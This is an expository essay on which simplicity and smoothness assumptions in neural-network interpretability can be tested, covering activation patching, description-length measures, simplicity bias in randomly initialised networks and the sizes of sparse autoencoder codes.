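# Simplicity and smoothness assumptions in interpreting neural networks, and which of them can be tested

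## What simplicity and smoothness mean when explaining a network

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers in the field usually prefer explanations that are short, mention few parts of the network, treat effects as additive and proportional, or assume that small changes have small effects. Each preference rests on an assumption, either about networks or about explanations in general. Experiments can check some of these assumptions. Researchers rely on others without having tested them, and a few are usually worded so that no network could prove them false.

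A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The trained network takes an input, such as an image or text converted to numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The numbers an internal layer computes for a given input are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron.

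Anyone who has a network's weights already has a complete causal account of every output, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). But that account consists of millions or billions of multiplications and additions, and nobody can learn much by reading it. An explanation is a more useful description of how the network produces its outputs, one that predicts what happens when somebody changes the inputs or the internals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, goes further and requires a mechanistic explanation to identify particular components, show how they fit together, predict new examples and hold up under interventions. A heat map of the pixels that mattered for a decision does not meet these requirements, though it may still be a good clue.

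### Features, circuits and activation patching

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to follow by hand. The input is four shapes in two pairs, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that it carries out exactly this algorithm, with four neurons holding the result for the first pair and four others holding the result for the second.

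"The first pair matches" is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that these activations must also affect what the network does. In the handmade network, each feature has its own group of neurons. Trained networks are rarely this tidy, and many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

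Researchers often look for features as directions in activation space, which has one axis per neuron, so that each list of activations is a point. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode features as directions or linear subspaces of this space. If it holds for a feature, a researcher can measure the feature's strength by projecting the activations onto its direction, and can strengthen or weaken the feature by adding or subtracting a multiple of that direction. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) distinguishes these two uses as measurement and intervention.

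A circuit is a subset of the network's components said to carry out one behaviour. To find which components belong in it, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace an internal activation with its value from another input and observe how the output changes. For example, when the handmade network receives triangle, triangle, triangle, square, it outputs False because the first pair matches and the second does not. We can also run it on square, triangle, triangle, triangle and copy the activations of the four neurons for the first pair into the original run. If those neurons hold the result of the first comparison, the network should now behave as if neither pair matched and output True, which it does.

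Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. With 81 possible inputs, there are 6,561 ways to pair an input with a donor for a single swap. Geiger and colleagues report agreement on every permitted intervention, as expected for a network built to implement the algorithm. When they instead trained a network on the task, they could not see from its weights whether it used the algorithm, and had to search for a rotation of the activations in which the algorithm's variables appeared. An alignment map is a function like this one, which translates activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm.

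Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network does, including under intervention. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. A table listing the right answer for all 81 inputs is perfectly faithful behaviourally to the handmade network, but it contains no intermediate steps, so it cannot predict the result of any swap.

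### Measures of simplicity and of smoothness

The table is also long. With the inputs in a fixed order, it takes 81 bits, one for each answer. Description length is the number of bits needed to state something in a chosen language. For explanations, it usually has two parts. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, count the bits of the explanation itself plus the bits needed to correct it until it matches the network. The explanation "always True" is very short but wrong on 36 of the 81 inputs, and specifying which 36 takes about 77 bits. The three-comparison algorithm needs no corrections. Whether it is shorter than the table depends on the language, since stating it takes only a few symbols if the language has a word for "compare" but may take more if it doesn't.

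Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object in a chosen programming language. Changing the language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, but for small objects that amount can exceed the difference between two rival explanations. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so researchers use substitutes.

The most common substitute is to count an explanation's parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this count parsimony and list it with description length and Kolmogorov complexity as the main measures of simplicity. They warn that different measures may rank explanations differently. For example, an explanation with three components that each do something intricate is more parsimonious than one with eight components that each do something trivial, but it may take longer to describe. They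 also admit that what counts as one entity is often unclear.

"Simplicity" is also ambiguous about what is being measured. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, distinguishes the length of an algorithm when rewritten in a programming language from the number of parameters the network uses to encode it. An algorithm that a programmer could write in one line may take up a large share of a network's parameters.

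Smoothness is the property that small changes in input or activation cause small, steady changes in output. One way to make this exact is to bound the slope. For a network output f and any two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. A small L means that no small change of input can move the output far. It says nothing about steadiness. The function sin(100x)/100 never has a slope steeper than 1, yet its slope swings from 1 to −1 and back over a distance of about 0.06, so the slope at a point is a poor guide to what happens a short way off.

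A bound on the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes, rules out such wiggling. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, then a straight-line forecast made from the slope at x is off by at most βd²/2 at a distance d. Halving the distance cuts this maximum error to a quarter. Many networks cannot satisfy a curvature bound everywhere because they use the function max(0, z), which is flat for negative z and rises in a straight line for positive z. Such a network is made of linear pieces joined at creases. The straight-line forecast is exact within a piece. Across pieces, the error depends on how many creases a change of a given size crosses and how sharply the slope turns at each.

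### Seven assumptions and the methods that use them

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) names two key assumptions that mechanistic interpretability (the branch of interpretability that studies networks' internal mechanisms) takes for granted: that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain the network's behaviour, and that a sparse subset of the network executes that algorithm. In support, the paper cites pruning studies, in which researchers delete a large share of a network's connections and lose little performance. It lists seven assumptions in total, including those behind other common methods.

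1. The network's function is simple. Researchers rely on this when they write down a short candidate algorithm and search the activations for its variables, as in the shapes example.
2. A few components suffice for a behaviour. This is the premise of circuit discovery, in which researchers patch or remove components and keep those that make a difference.
3. Internal units have few, linearly encoded meanings. Sparse autoencoders, models trained to rebuild activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, have this built into their design.
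4. A shorter explanation is more probably true. Anyone who selects the candidate with the smallest description length, and then reports it as the network's actual mechanism, depends on this.
5. Outputs vary smoothly with inputs. Gradient explanations, which score each part of an input by the slope of the output with respect to it, need this if the scores are to hold for changes of any size.
6. Outputs vary nearly linearly with activations. Attribution patching uses this to estimate the result of a patch without running it, by multiplying the change in the activation by the slope of the output.
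7. Related inputs lie on smooth shapes in activation space. Some researchers fit a curve or surface through the activations for, say, the days of the week, and treat the points in between as meaningful. The mathematical name for such a shape, one that looks flat when viewed closely enough, is a manifold.

One of these assumptions can be true while another is false. A network might compute a very simple function using thousands of components that each contribute a little. It might also represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which would support the assumption about smooth shapes but count against the assumption that each meaning has its own direction.

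### A claim about networks, a claim about truth, and a working rule

"Prefer the sparse explanation" can mean three different things. The first is that networks are in fact sparse, so that a handful of components produces a typical behaviour. This is a claim about the network, and one could check it without comparing explanations. The second is that when a small circuit and a large one fit the evidence equally well, the small one is more likely to be the real mechanism. This is a claim about which explanation is true. The third is only that it is useful to try small circuits first. This is a working rule that guides the search for explanations, without claiming that the smaller ones are more likely to be true.

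The literature contains all three. The two key assumptions that Méloux and colleagues name are claims about networks. *Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, counts simplicity among the "explanatory virtues", which it defines as reliable indicators of truth, so its claim is about which explanation to believe. Gauderis and colleagues recommend choosing the most concise of the explanations that are faithful and made of separately describable parts, which by itself is only an instruction. The same choice can also be justified in two ways. In their paper on the philosophy of explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that anybody who uses a sparse autoencoder commits to sparse, linearly represented features. They say researchers make such commitments either because they seem to be good priors or because people will find the results easier to understand. The second reason would hold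 even if the network's own features were dense and tangled.

Confusing the three leads to bad inferences. If a rule has produced many readable explanations, that doesn't show the explanations are true. And even when a network has been shown to be complicated, trying simple hypotheses first can still be reasonable, because it may still be the easiest way to discover where they fail.

### Ten bits against ten experiments

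If we treat a preference for short explanations as a claim that they are more likely to be true, how much it matters depends on how much evidence there is to weigh against it. Suppose two explanations of the same behaviour, 20 and 30 bits long, fit everything observed so far equally well. Each needs a prior, which is the probability we assign it before counting that evidence. A common choice is 2^(−length), which halves the probability for every additional bit. The shorter explanation then starts with odds of 2^(−20) to 2^(−30), or 1,024 to 1.

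Suppose a researcher runs ten new interventions, and each result is twice as probable under the longer explanation as under the shorter one. For example, the longer explanation might give the observed output a probability of 80 per cent each time, and the shorter one 40 per cent. The network itself may be deterministic, but the explanations leave out detail and so can only give probabilities for its output. If the results are independent given either explanation, Bayes' rule doubles the odds in favour of the longer one with each result. Ten results multiply those odds by 1,024, which cancels the shorter explanation's initial advantage and makes the two equally probable. One more such result makes the longer explanation twice as probable as the shorter one.

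The same calculation can be done in bits. *From Probability to Consilience* (2020) explains that simplicity enters Bayesian reasoning through the prior, and that on a logarithmic scale it adds to the contribution of the evidence. Each intervention adds one more bit to the shorter explanation's total than to the longer one's, so after ten interventions that total has risen from 20 bits to 30.

A researcher can run thousands of interventions in an afternoon, so a ten-bit head start that ten interventions could overcome would be negligible if they were all informative. But patching the same neuron in a hundred nearly identical sentences provides much less evidence than a hundred independent results. Worse, some pairs of explanations predict the same outcome for every intervention anyone has thought to try. The results then don't change the odds between the two explanations, and any preference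 for one comes entirely from the prior.

### What makes an assumption testable

An assumption is testable if it rules out some result that an experiment could produce. Assumptions usually fail this condition because they are worded vaguely. "Some simple algorithm explains the network" rules out nothing until someone says how simple the algorithm must be and how accurately it must match the network. "These ten components reproduce the network's answer on at least 95 per cent of new inputs" is testable because an experiment could find a lower percentage. Claims about smoothness can also rule out nothing. Every finite network built from linear steps and max(0, x) obeys the slope bound for some value of L, so the only interesting question is how large L is over changes of the size one cares about.

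Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong linear representation hypothesis, on which linear features represent all concepts best, from a weak one, on which only some concepts have such a representation. One clear counterexample would refute the strong form, but no number of them can refute the weak form, which a single success confirms. Barez and colleagues describe the field's core hypotheses in general as not yet rigorously proven.

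There is some evidence that interpretability researchers seldom test their assumptions in ways that could prove them false. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, read ten well-known interpretability papers and found no such test of the assumptions behind their causal claims, though three papers included a partial sensitivity check. For example, activation patching requires assuming that the components studied account for all the causal pathways and that a patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, but the papers rarely say so. The ten papers were hand-picked and coded by one person, so the count cannot show how common the problem is. In a second audit, two coders found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of 30 papers, but they worked from titles and abstracts, which would be unlikely to reveal one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), written from outside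 the field, is consistent with these findings. It describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and suggests that theorists could work on formalising its core assumptions.

Four kinds of test could show that the assumptions are false. One uses held-out interventions, which are changes to the network's inputs or internals that were not used to build the explanation. The explanation must predict their results. This guards against explanations that fit only the cases they were built from. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) likewise treats a feature's description as a hypothesis to test on new examples that should activate the feature and on similar ones that should not.

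A null network is one known to lack the mechanism in question, such as a network with random weights. If a method produces an equally neat explanation for a null network, its neat explanation of the trained network is weak evidence that the mechanism exists there. The same survey of sparse autoencoders separates two versions of this check, one that randomises parts of the autoencoder and one that randomises the network under study, because each exposes a different source of apparent meaning.

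Researchers can compare an explanation with the truth when they know the network's mechanism, as they do for the handmade network that compares shapes. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) does something similar with artificial activations. It packs 1,000 known features into 768 dimensions and measures how many a method recovers, which is impossible on real networks because nobody knows their true features. Handmade examples may be tidier than trained networks, but they are still needed most for testing the assumption that shorter explanations are more probably true, because the test requires counting how often the shorter of two well-fitting explanations was the right one.

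The natural test of a smoothness assumption is a perturbation sweep. The researcher changes an input or an activation by increasing amounts, records the output at each, and compares it with a straight-line prediction from the starting point. If the curvature is bounded, the largest possible prediction error grows with the square of the step size. An abrupt jump in the output at a small step would show that any such bound is too loose to be useful. A slope-based explanation can be trusted only up to the step size at which the straight-line prediction fails.

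## The view that simpler explanations are more probable because training favours simple functions

The best argument for a prior that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it comes from neural networks. Far more settings of a network's weights compute simple functions than complicated ones, at least in the networks that researchers have sampled, and training seems to find each function with a probability roughly proportional to the number of settings that compute it. If both hold for the network under study, a simple account of what it computes starts out more probable than a complicated one, much as two dice are more likely to total seven than twelve because more combinations give seven. The tendency of architectures and training to yield simple functions is called simplicity bias.

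### Drawing weights at random

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured the bias on a network small enough to record exactly which function it computed. The network has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and one output, also 0 or 1. The inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so a function is a table of 128 rows with an output of 0 or 1 in each. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38, and the researchers checked that the network can express almost all of them.

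They drew the weights at random, without any training, noted which function the network computed, and repeated this up to ten billion times. Some functions came up repeatedly, although the chance of seeing any function twice in 100 million draws would be below 1 in 10^22 if all functions were equally probable. The frequencies fit a formula in which the rth most common function has probability 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. By that formula, the most common function accounts for about 1 per cent of draws, some 10^36 times its share under equal probabilities.

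To compare frequency with complexity, the researchers wrote each function's outputs as a string of 128 binary digits and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts the distinct patterns in the string and is related to common file compression methods. In the version defined in the 2023 preprint of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, a 128-digit string scores seven times its number of patterns, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, and a string of all 0s or all 1s scores 7. The scores are rough, since random strings score as high as 179 even though 128 bits are enough to write one out.

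Every function that appeared often had a low Lempel-Ziv score. Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar correlations when they replaced this score with the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, or with measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. So the result does not depend on using the Lempel-Ziv score, though the measures pick up different regularities.

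### The complexity bound

The researchers compared their results with an upper limit on how probable a function can be:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network and the method of estimating complexity, but not on f. If a is 1, the upper bound on P(f) falls with complexity at the same rate as the prior 2^(−length) falls with length.

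Such a limit follows from a coding argument. Suppose we give each function a code word of about −log₂ P(f) bits, so that a function produced by 1 in 1,024 of the weight settings gets ten bits and rarer functions get longer words. A program that contains a description of the network can reconstruct this code by running through all the weight settings, and can then turn any code word back into its function. The Kolmogorov complexity of f is therefore at most about −log₂ P(f) plus a fixed amount for the network. Rearranging gives the bound, with a equal to 1 and b equal to the fixed amount. The argument assumes a finite number of possible weight settings, as on a computer. It is informative only if the network has a short description compared with the functions it computes, and if many weight settings produce the same function.

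The bound is only an upper limit, so a function's probability may be far below it. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that the theory does not prove a network is biased, and only predicts what form any bias will take. A device that could compute only "always 0" and "always 1" would also satisfy the bound. The evidence for simplicity bias therefore comes from the sampling.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) also gives a proof for one very small case, a perceptron, which is a single neuron that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive. If the weights are as likely to be positive as negative and there is no constant term, every possible number of 1s in the output table is equally probable. With seven inputs, that number runs from 0 to 127, because the row of all zeros always gives 0. The single function that always outputs 0 therefore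 has a probability of 1 in 128, the same as all the many functions with 64 ones combined.

### From random networks to trained ones

Nobody needs an explanation of a network with random weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, use Bayes' rule to get from random networks to trained ones. The prior is P(f), the frequency under random sampling. The likelihood is 1 if f gives the right answer on every example in the training set S, and 0 otherwise. The probability of f after training is then

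P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

for every function that fits the training set, where P(S) is the total prior probability of all such functions. On this model, training strikes out the functions that make a mistake and leaves the odds among the others as they were. If two functions both fit, differ by ten bits and lie close to the ceiling with a = 1, the simpler one is about a thousand times more probable. This is the same head start as in the earlier comparison of a 20-bit and a 30-bit explanation, but now it rests on a measurement.

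Real training adjusts a network's weights gradually, by stochastic gradient descent, rather than drawing random weights until a network fits, so experiments are needed to test whether it finds the same functions. Mingard and colleagues trained seven-input networks from 1,000 random starting points and training sets, and found that the complexities of the learned functions closely matched the Bayesian prediction. The preprint cites an earlier comparison that found approximate agreement for three architectures on two image datasets and one dataset of film reviews.

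### What happens when the bias is weaker

Earlier studies could not change the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their good predictions. Mingard and colleagues varied the bias by increasing the spread of the initial weights from 1 to 8 in networks with ten layers of 40 neurons and the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Large weights push such a network into a chaotic regime, in which similar inputs lead to increasingly unrelated activations as they pass through the layers. The preprint shows that with infinite depth and infinitely large weights, all functions become equally probable and no bias is left.

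The researchers trained these networks on 64 of the 128 rows and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any given 64 rows, and a learner that picks among them at random gets half the test rows wrong on average. On simple targets, networks with a weight spread of 8 made significantly more errors than those with a spread of 1. Both did badly on very complex targets. With a spread of 1, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target, while with a spread of 8 the learned functions were typically more complex. In another test, with 100 training rows and 10,000 samples, networks with a spread of 8 never learned a function scoring below about 70, and those with a spread of 1 never learned one scoring above about 70.

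The chaotic networks are still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that, at a spread of 8, each of the simplest functions is about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with every bit of complexity, so this bias is too weak to make the network likely to compute a simple one. For example, if each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−0.8K), where K is its complexity in bits, a particular 100-bit function is 2^64 times less probable than a particular 20-bit function. There are 2^80 times as many 100-bit functions, however, so the network is 2^16 = 65,536 times more likely to compute some 100-bit function than some 20-bit one. The two effects cancel only when the exponent is −K, which is close to what the researchers measured at a spread of 1.

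Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, uses Zipf's law to describe the same balance. Under this law, a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. The two descriptions agree because about 2^K functions are at least as simple as a function of complexity K, so its rank is about 2^K. His thesis also presents a proof that a prior of this shape is necessary for efficient learning.

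Simplicity bias makes a particular simple function more likely than a particular complex one, but even in the best case, a network with random weights is about as likely overall to compute a function of high complexity as one of low complexity. For trained networks to end up with simple functions, the tasks must be simple too. In an article for the University of Oxford, the physicist Ard Louis, one of the paper's authors, explains that deep networks do no better than guessing when averaged over all Boolean functions (functions with true-or-false answers). There is some evidence that common tasks are simple in this sense. The preprint cites an estimate that the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, effectively vary along only about 15 dimensions, and that the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers each, vary along about 35.

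### Low frequencies and low sensitivity

The sampled networks may have a narrower bias than one towards "functions with a short program". *Neural Redshift* (2024) measures the complexity of random networks by the frequencies of the waves that add up to the function, the order of the polynomials that add up to it, and how far its table of inputs and outputs can be compressed. A function made of low frequencies changes slowly as its input changes, so a bias towards low frequencies is close to a bias towards smoothness.

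For binary inputs, the counterpart of smoothness is low sensitivity, which means that flipping one input seldom flips the output. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves that the functions computed by random deep networks are insensitive even to large changes in their inputs, and infers that they should also be simple by several other measures. It adds that random networks are still unlikely to produce some simple functions.

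Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, show a similar pattern before training. According to the preprint of the Occam's razor paper, Bhattamishra and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers with random weights compute functions with lower sensitivity than randomly chosen functions. *Neural Redshift* likewise finds that random-weight transformers produce low-complexity sequences, and that changing the architecture can affect how low the complexity is.

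### Do simple functions take up much of the weight space?

The coding argument shows that any function taking up a large share of the weight settings must have a short description. To treat simplicity as evidence, we also need the reverse, that functions with short descriptions take up a large share. People disagree about this.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* supports this view by considering the conditions a perceptron's weights must satisfy to compute a given function, for example that one weight is larger than the sum of two others. Each further condition leaves fewer weight settings that satisfy them all. A simple procedure matches each list of conditions one-to-one with a function, so a function that needs a complicated list should itself be complicated. On this account, if only a small share of weight settings compute a function, that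 is a sign that the function is complex. Less formally, when a function's share is tiny, almost every weight matters, so writing out the weights may be about the shortest way to specify the function.

A function may have a much shorter description than its list of weights, but one that the architecture cannot express compactly. The preprint gives an example with five binary inputs, so each function's truth table has 32 rows. The string 0011 repeated eight times is the function that copies the fourth input, and 1001 repeated eight times is the function that outputs 1 when the last two inputs match. A programmer could write either in one line. Yet the matching function never appeared in 100 million random draws from a ten-layer network, and networks trained on 16 of the 32 rows generalised less well on it than on copying. The handmade network that compares shapes performs this matching operation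 in its final step.

Parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is even, is a more extreme case. It also takes one line to program, but it has the highest possible sensitivity because flipping any single input changes the answer. With five inputs, the trained networks did worse on parity than random guessing. Enough data can overcome this, since with seven inputs and 100 of the 128 rows used for training, the networks learned both parity and the matching function.

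Suppose we train a fully connected network to copy binary numbers and show it only odd ones, so the last digit is always 1. The neuron that outputs this digit can fit the data equally well by always outputting 1 or by copying the last input, and no shared weights link it to how the network copies the other digits. We should expect the network to fail on even numbers, although "output the input" is about as short as a program can be.

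Defenders of the link between simplicity and share have two replies. The first is that different complexity measures correlate well with each other on small Boolean functions. This is true, but the preprint acknowledges that no such comparisons were known for popular image datasets, and a correlation across many functions is compatible with large exceptions. The second is that functions like matching, which have low complexity and low probability, account for little of the total probability. But this only concerns how often a random network computes such a function. Engineers choose the tasks they train networks on, and these tasks may well require comparing or counting.

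The exceptions seem to me to refute the general claim, at least if "simple" means having a short program. Networks do still favour functions that are simple for their own architecture. But an explanation's length in English or in a programming language is at best an approximate guide to that kind of simplicity, so the prior 2^(−length) has the same error.

### Does the bias carry over to language models?

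*Neural Redshift* finds that the bias also depends on common network components: the activation function max(0, z), usually called ReLU; residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output; and layer normalisation, which rescales activations. Networks with ReLU keep their bias at any depth and weight size. With other activation functions, the size of the weights can strengthen or weaken the bias, and a network whose parameters describe waves directly can avoid it altogether. *Neural Redshift* also reports adjusting the bias deliberately, for instance to help networks learn arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, a task that requires a complex function by its measures.

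For image classifiers, the evidence is indirect. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled the weights of a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The probability of a labelling correlated strongly with its simplicity. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 from CIFAR-10, and found that larger initial weights and more layers led to more errors on new images, as in the Boolean experiments. When they replaced a quarter or half of the MNIST labels with random ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more biased networks shrank. The researchers could not calculate the likelihoods for networks this big, so they argue from the resemblance between these results and those from the small system.

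None of these experiments examined a trained language model. There is some reason to expect a similar bias there, since transformers usually contain residual connections and layer normalisation. But it is less certain that findings from networks with random weights apply to trained ones. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training algorithm adds to the one present at the start. Mingard's thesis finds that training approximates Bayesian sampling in very wide networks, and that feature learning, in which a network's internal representations change during training, appears where this approximation fails. Interpretability researchers usually want to explain those learned representations. The Bayesian approximation, which gives the best support for a simplicity prior, is therefore least reliable for the networks to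 which they would apply that prior. Louis also cautions that the theory is too broad to explain why one architecture outperforms another on particular data.

### A simple function may have a messy mechanism

If a large language model has a strong bias towards simple functions, knowing this would help us predict its answers to untried inputs, but it would help much less in explaining how the model arrives at those answers. On the shapes task, for example, the table of answers and the three-comparison algorithm compute the same function, so we cannot use a prior over functions to determine which one a network uses.

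The sampling experiments do not bear on this, because they lump together all the weight settings that give the same outputs. If we sort those settings by mechanism, the probability of a function is a sum,

P(f) = P(m₁) + P(m₂) + P(m₃) + …,

with one term for each mechanism m that computes f. A simple function may have a large total because one neat mechanism is very common, or because an enormous number of untidy mechanisms are each rare.

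A random network can behave simply without having a simple mechanism. Some of the networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled will output 0 on all 128 inputs, and no function is simpler than that. But such a network still has 1,920 randomly drawn weights, and its hidden neurons respond differently to different inputs. "It always outputs 0" describes the network's behaviour perfectly on those inputs, but it gives us no good reason to expect a 0 if we replace half the activations in one layer with their values from another input, because the network is then in a state that none of the 128 inputs produces.

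Even if training favours simple functions, it may not favour simple mechanisms, as the counting argument about chaotic networks shows. Suppose a function can be computed by one tidy mechanism of 20 bits or by any of a class of untidy mechanisms of 100 bits. Even if each untidy mechanism is 2^80 times less probable than the tidy one, the untidy mechanisms are more probable in total if there are more than 2^80 of them. Networks can be untidy in many ways, such as duplicating work or having neurons whose effects other neurons cancel out. But exact cancellation needs carefully matched weights, which makes it rare in a random draw. We can't tell by reasoning alone which consideration is stronger.

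Theories of training do not currently settle the question either. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes the emerging theory as concerned mainly with coarse, aggregate statistics of learning. Such a theory could correctly predict a network's error rate without determining which of two circuits the network uses.

Measuring a bias over mechanisms would require training many networks that compute the same function, identifying the mechanism in each, and checking whether shorter mechanisms appear more often than expected from how many of them there are. This is far harder than recording outputs, unless the networks are simple enough for their mechanisms to be read off the weights. Mingard's thesis studies a restricted network of this kind, in which architectures correspond one-to-one with logical formulas in a standard form. Such a formula lists alternatives, each requiring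 certain inputs to be 1 and others to be 0. The smallest total weight that suffices for a function corresponds to the length of its shortest formula. Mingard finds that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training, pushes this network towards the shortest formulas. In this case a bias towards simple functions comes with a bias towards simple mechanisms, but the network, unlike ordinary ones, was built so that its weights represent a formula.

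## The view that a good explanation is by definition a short and accurate one

Someone can prefer short explanations without believing that networks are simple. People want explanations so they can predict a network's behaviour without working through billions of multiplications, and a description as long as the network does not help with that. On this view, shortness is part of what makes an explanation good, just as accuracy is, so nobody has to show that short explanations are more likely to be true.

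The usual way to combine the two qualities is the two-part score from the shapes example:

total = L(E) + L(N | E).

The minimum description length principle selects the explanation E of a network N with the smallest L(E) + L(N | E), where L(E) is the length of the explanation and L(N | E) is the length of the corrections that turn its predictions into the network's behaviour. A Bayesian with the prior 2^(−length) does the same arithmetic, so may rank explanations in the same order. But the Bayesian concludes that the top-ranked explanation is the most probable one, while a follower of this view concludes only that it conveys the behaviour in the fewest bits.

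Adding an explanation's length to the length of the corrections it needs can favor a very short explanation that is mostly wrong. Suppose explanation A takes 10 bits and needs 115 bits of corrections, while explanation B takes 120 bits and needs 10. A has the lower total, 125 bits to 130, although nearly all of it is corrections. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a limit on the error first and look for the shortest explanation within it. With a limit of 50 bits of corrections, only B qualifies. They can treat length and error separately because a researcher has the whole network and can work out exactly how wrong an explanation is, unlike a scientist with noisy measurements.

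### What a sparse code costs

Suppose we use a sparse autoencoder to send the activations for one token (a word or piece of a word) to someone who already has the autoencoder's dictionary. We need to name the active entries and give the strength of each. Sparsity is the number of active entries, so it doesn't include how many bits it takes to name each one.

For example, one autoencoder might describe each token with 64 active entries out of 16,384. Since 16,384 is 2^14, naming one entry takes 14 bits, and naming all 64 takes 896. The order of the names doesn't matter, and there are about 2^296 ways to order 64 entries, so an efficient code saves 296 bits and needs about 600. A second autoencoder uses only 16 entries per token, but out of 1,048,576, or 2^20. Naming them takes 320 bits if the code records their order and about 276 if it doesn't. The second autoencoder has a quarter as many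 active entries but needs nearly half as many bits to name them. With 7 bits added for the strength of each entry, the totals are about 1,048 and 388 bits per token.

The second dictionary is also 64 times larger, and we have to send it once. If each entry is a list of 768 numbers at 8 bits each, the first dictionary takes about 100 million bits and the second about 6.4 billion. The second autoencoder saves 660 bits per token, so it needs about 9.6 million tokens to make up for its larger dictionary. For any shorter text, the first, less sparse autoencoder gives the shorter description, assuming they are equally accurate.

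With enough text, the dictionary adds a negligible amount to the description length per token, but sparsity is still a poor guide. The sparsest possible code has one active entry per token, which we could achieve by giving every possible passage its own dictionary entry. The dictionary would then be a list of the activations we were trying to explain.

### Choosing autoencoders by description length

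Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing among autoencoders by description length instead of sparsity. They give an example from the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at a layer with 768 activations per token. Sending those activations directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits per token. A published autoencoder for that layer uses 65 of its 25,000 entries per token, which takes 1,405 bits by their formula.

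They report 13,993 bits for the sparsest extreme, which has one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. This figure seems to be a mistake. Naming the entry takes about 1,999 bits and stating its strength takes 7. Their formula adds these two numbers, which gives 2,006, but the reported figure is the result of multiplying them. With the corrected figure, the autoencoder's code is still the shortest of the three, but the extreme code comes second instead of last. None of the figures includes the dictionary, which would be impossibly large for the extreme code. The comparison also favours the autoencoder, as the researchers acknowledge, because it captures only 93 per cent of the variance in the activations, while the other two lose nothing.

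Ayonrinde and colleagues also describe a toy case in which the sparser description can be the longer one. Two properties, A and B, can each be present or absent. One autoencoder has an entry for each property. Another has three entries, for A alone, B alone and both together, so it never uses more than one at a time and is sparser on average. Suppose A and B are each present half the time, independently. The first autoencoder has one active entry on average and needs 2 bits. The second has only 0.75 active entries on average but needs 2.43 bits, because each of its three entries is active a quarter of the time and takes 0.81 bits on average to describe as active or inactive. If A and B usually occur together, the second description can be shorter. With both present 45 per cent of the time and each alone 5 per cent of the time, the second autoencoder needs 1.57 bits and the first still needs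 2.

The three-entry version is longer in the first case only because the code describes each entry separately. A code that took into account that no two of the three entries are ever active together would need just 2 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate descriptions because people cannot keep track of all the possible combinations of features. The score therefore depends on an assumption about human readers as well as on the activations.

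To choose an autoencoder, the researchers fix the largest error they will accept, then train autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and sparsities that meet this limit. They round the strengths as coarsely as the limit allows, calculate the average number of bits each autoencoder needs, and pick the one that needs the fewest. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the chosen autoencoder had features that looked like pen strokes and could appear in several digits. Less sparse autoencoders had features like small fragments or dots, and sparser ones had features that resembled whole digits from the dataset.

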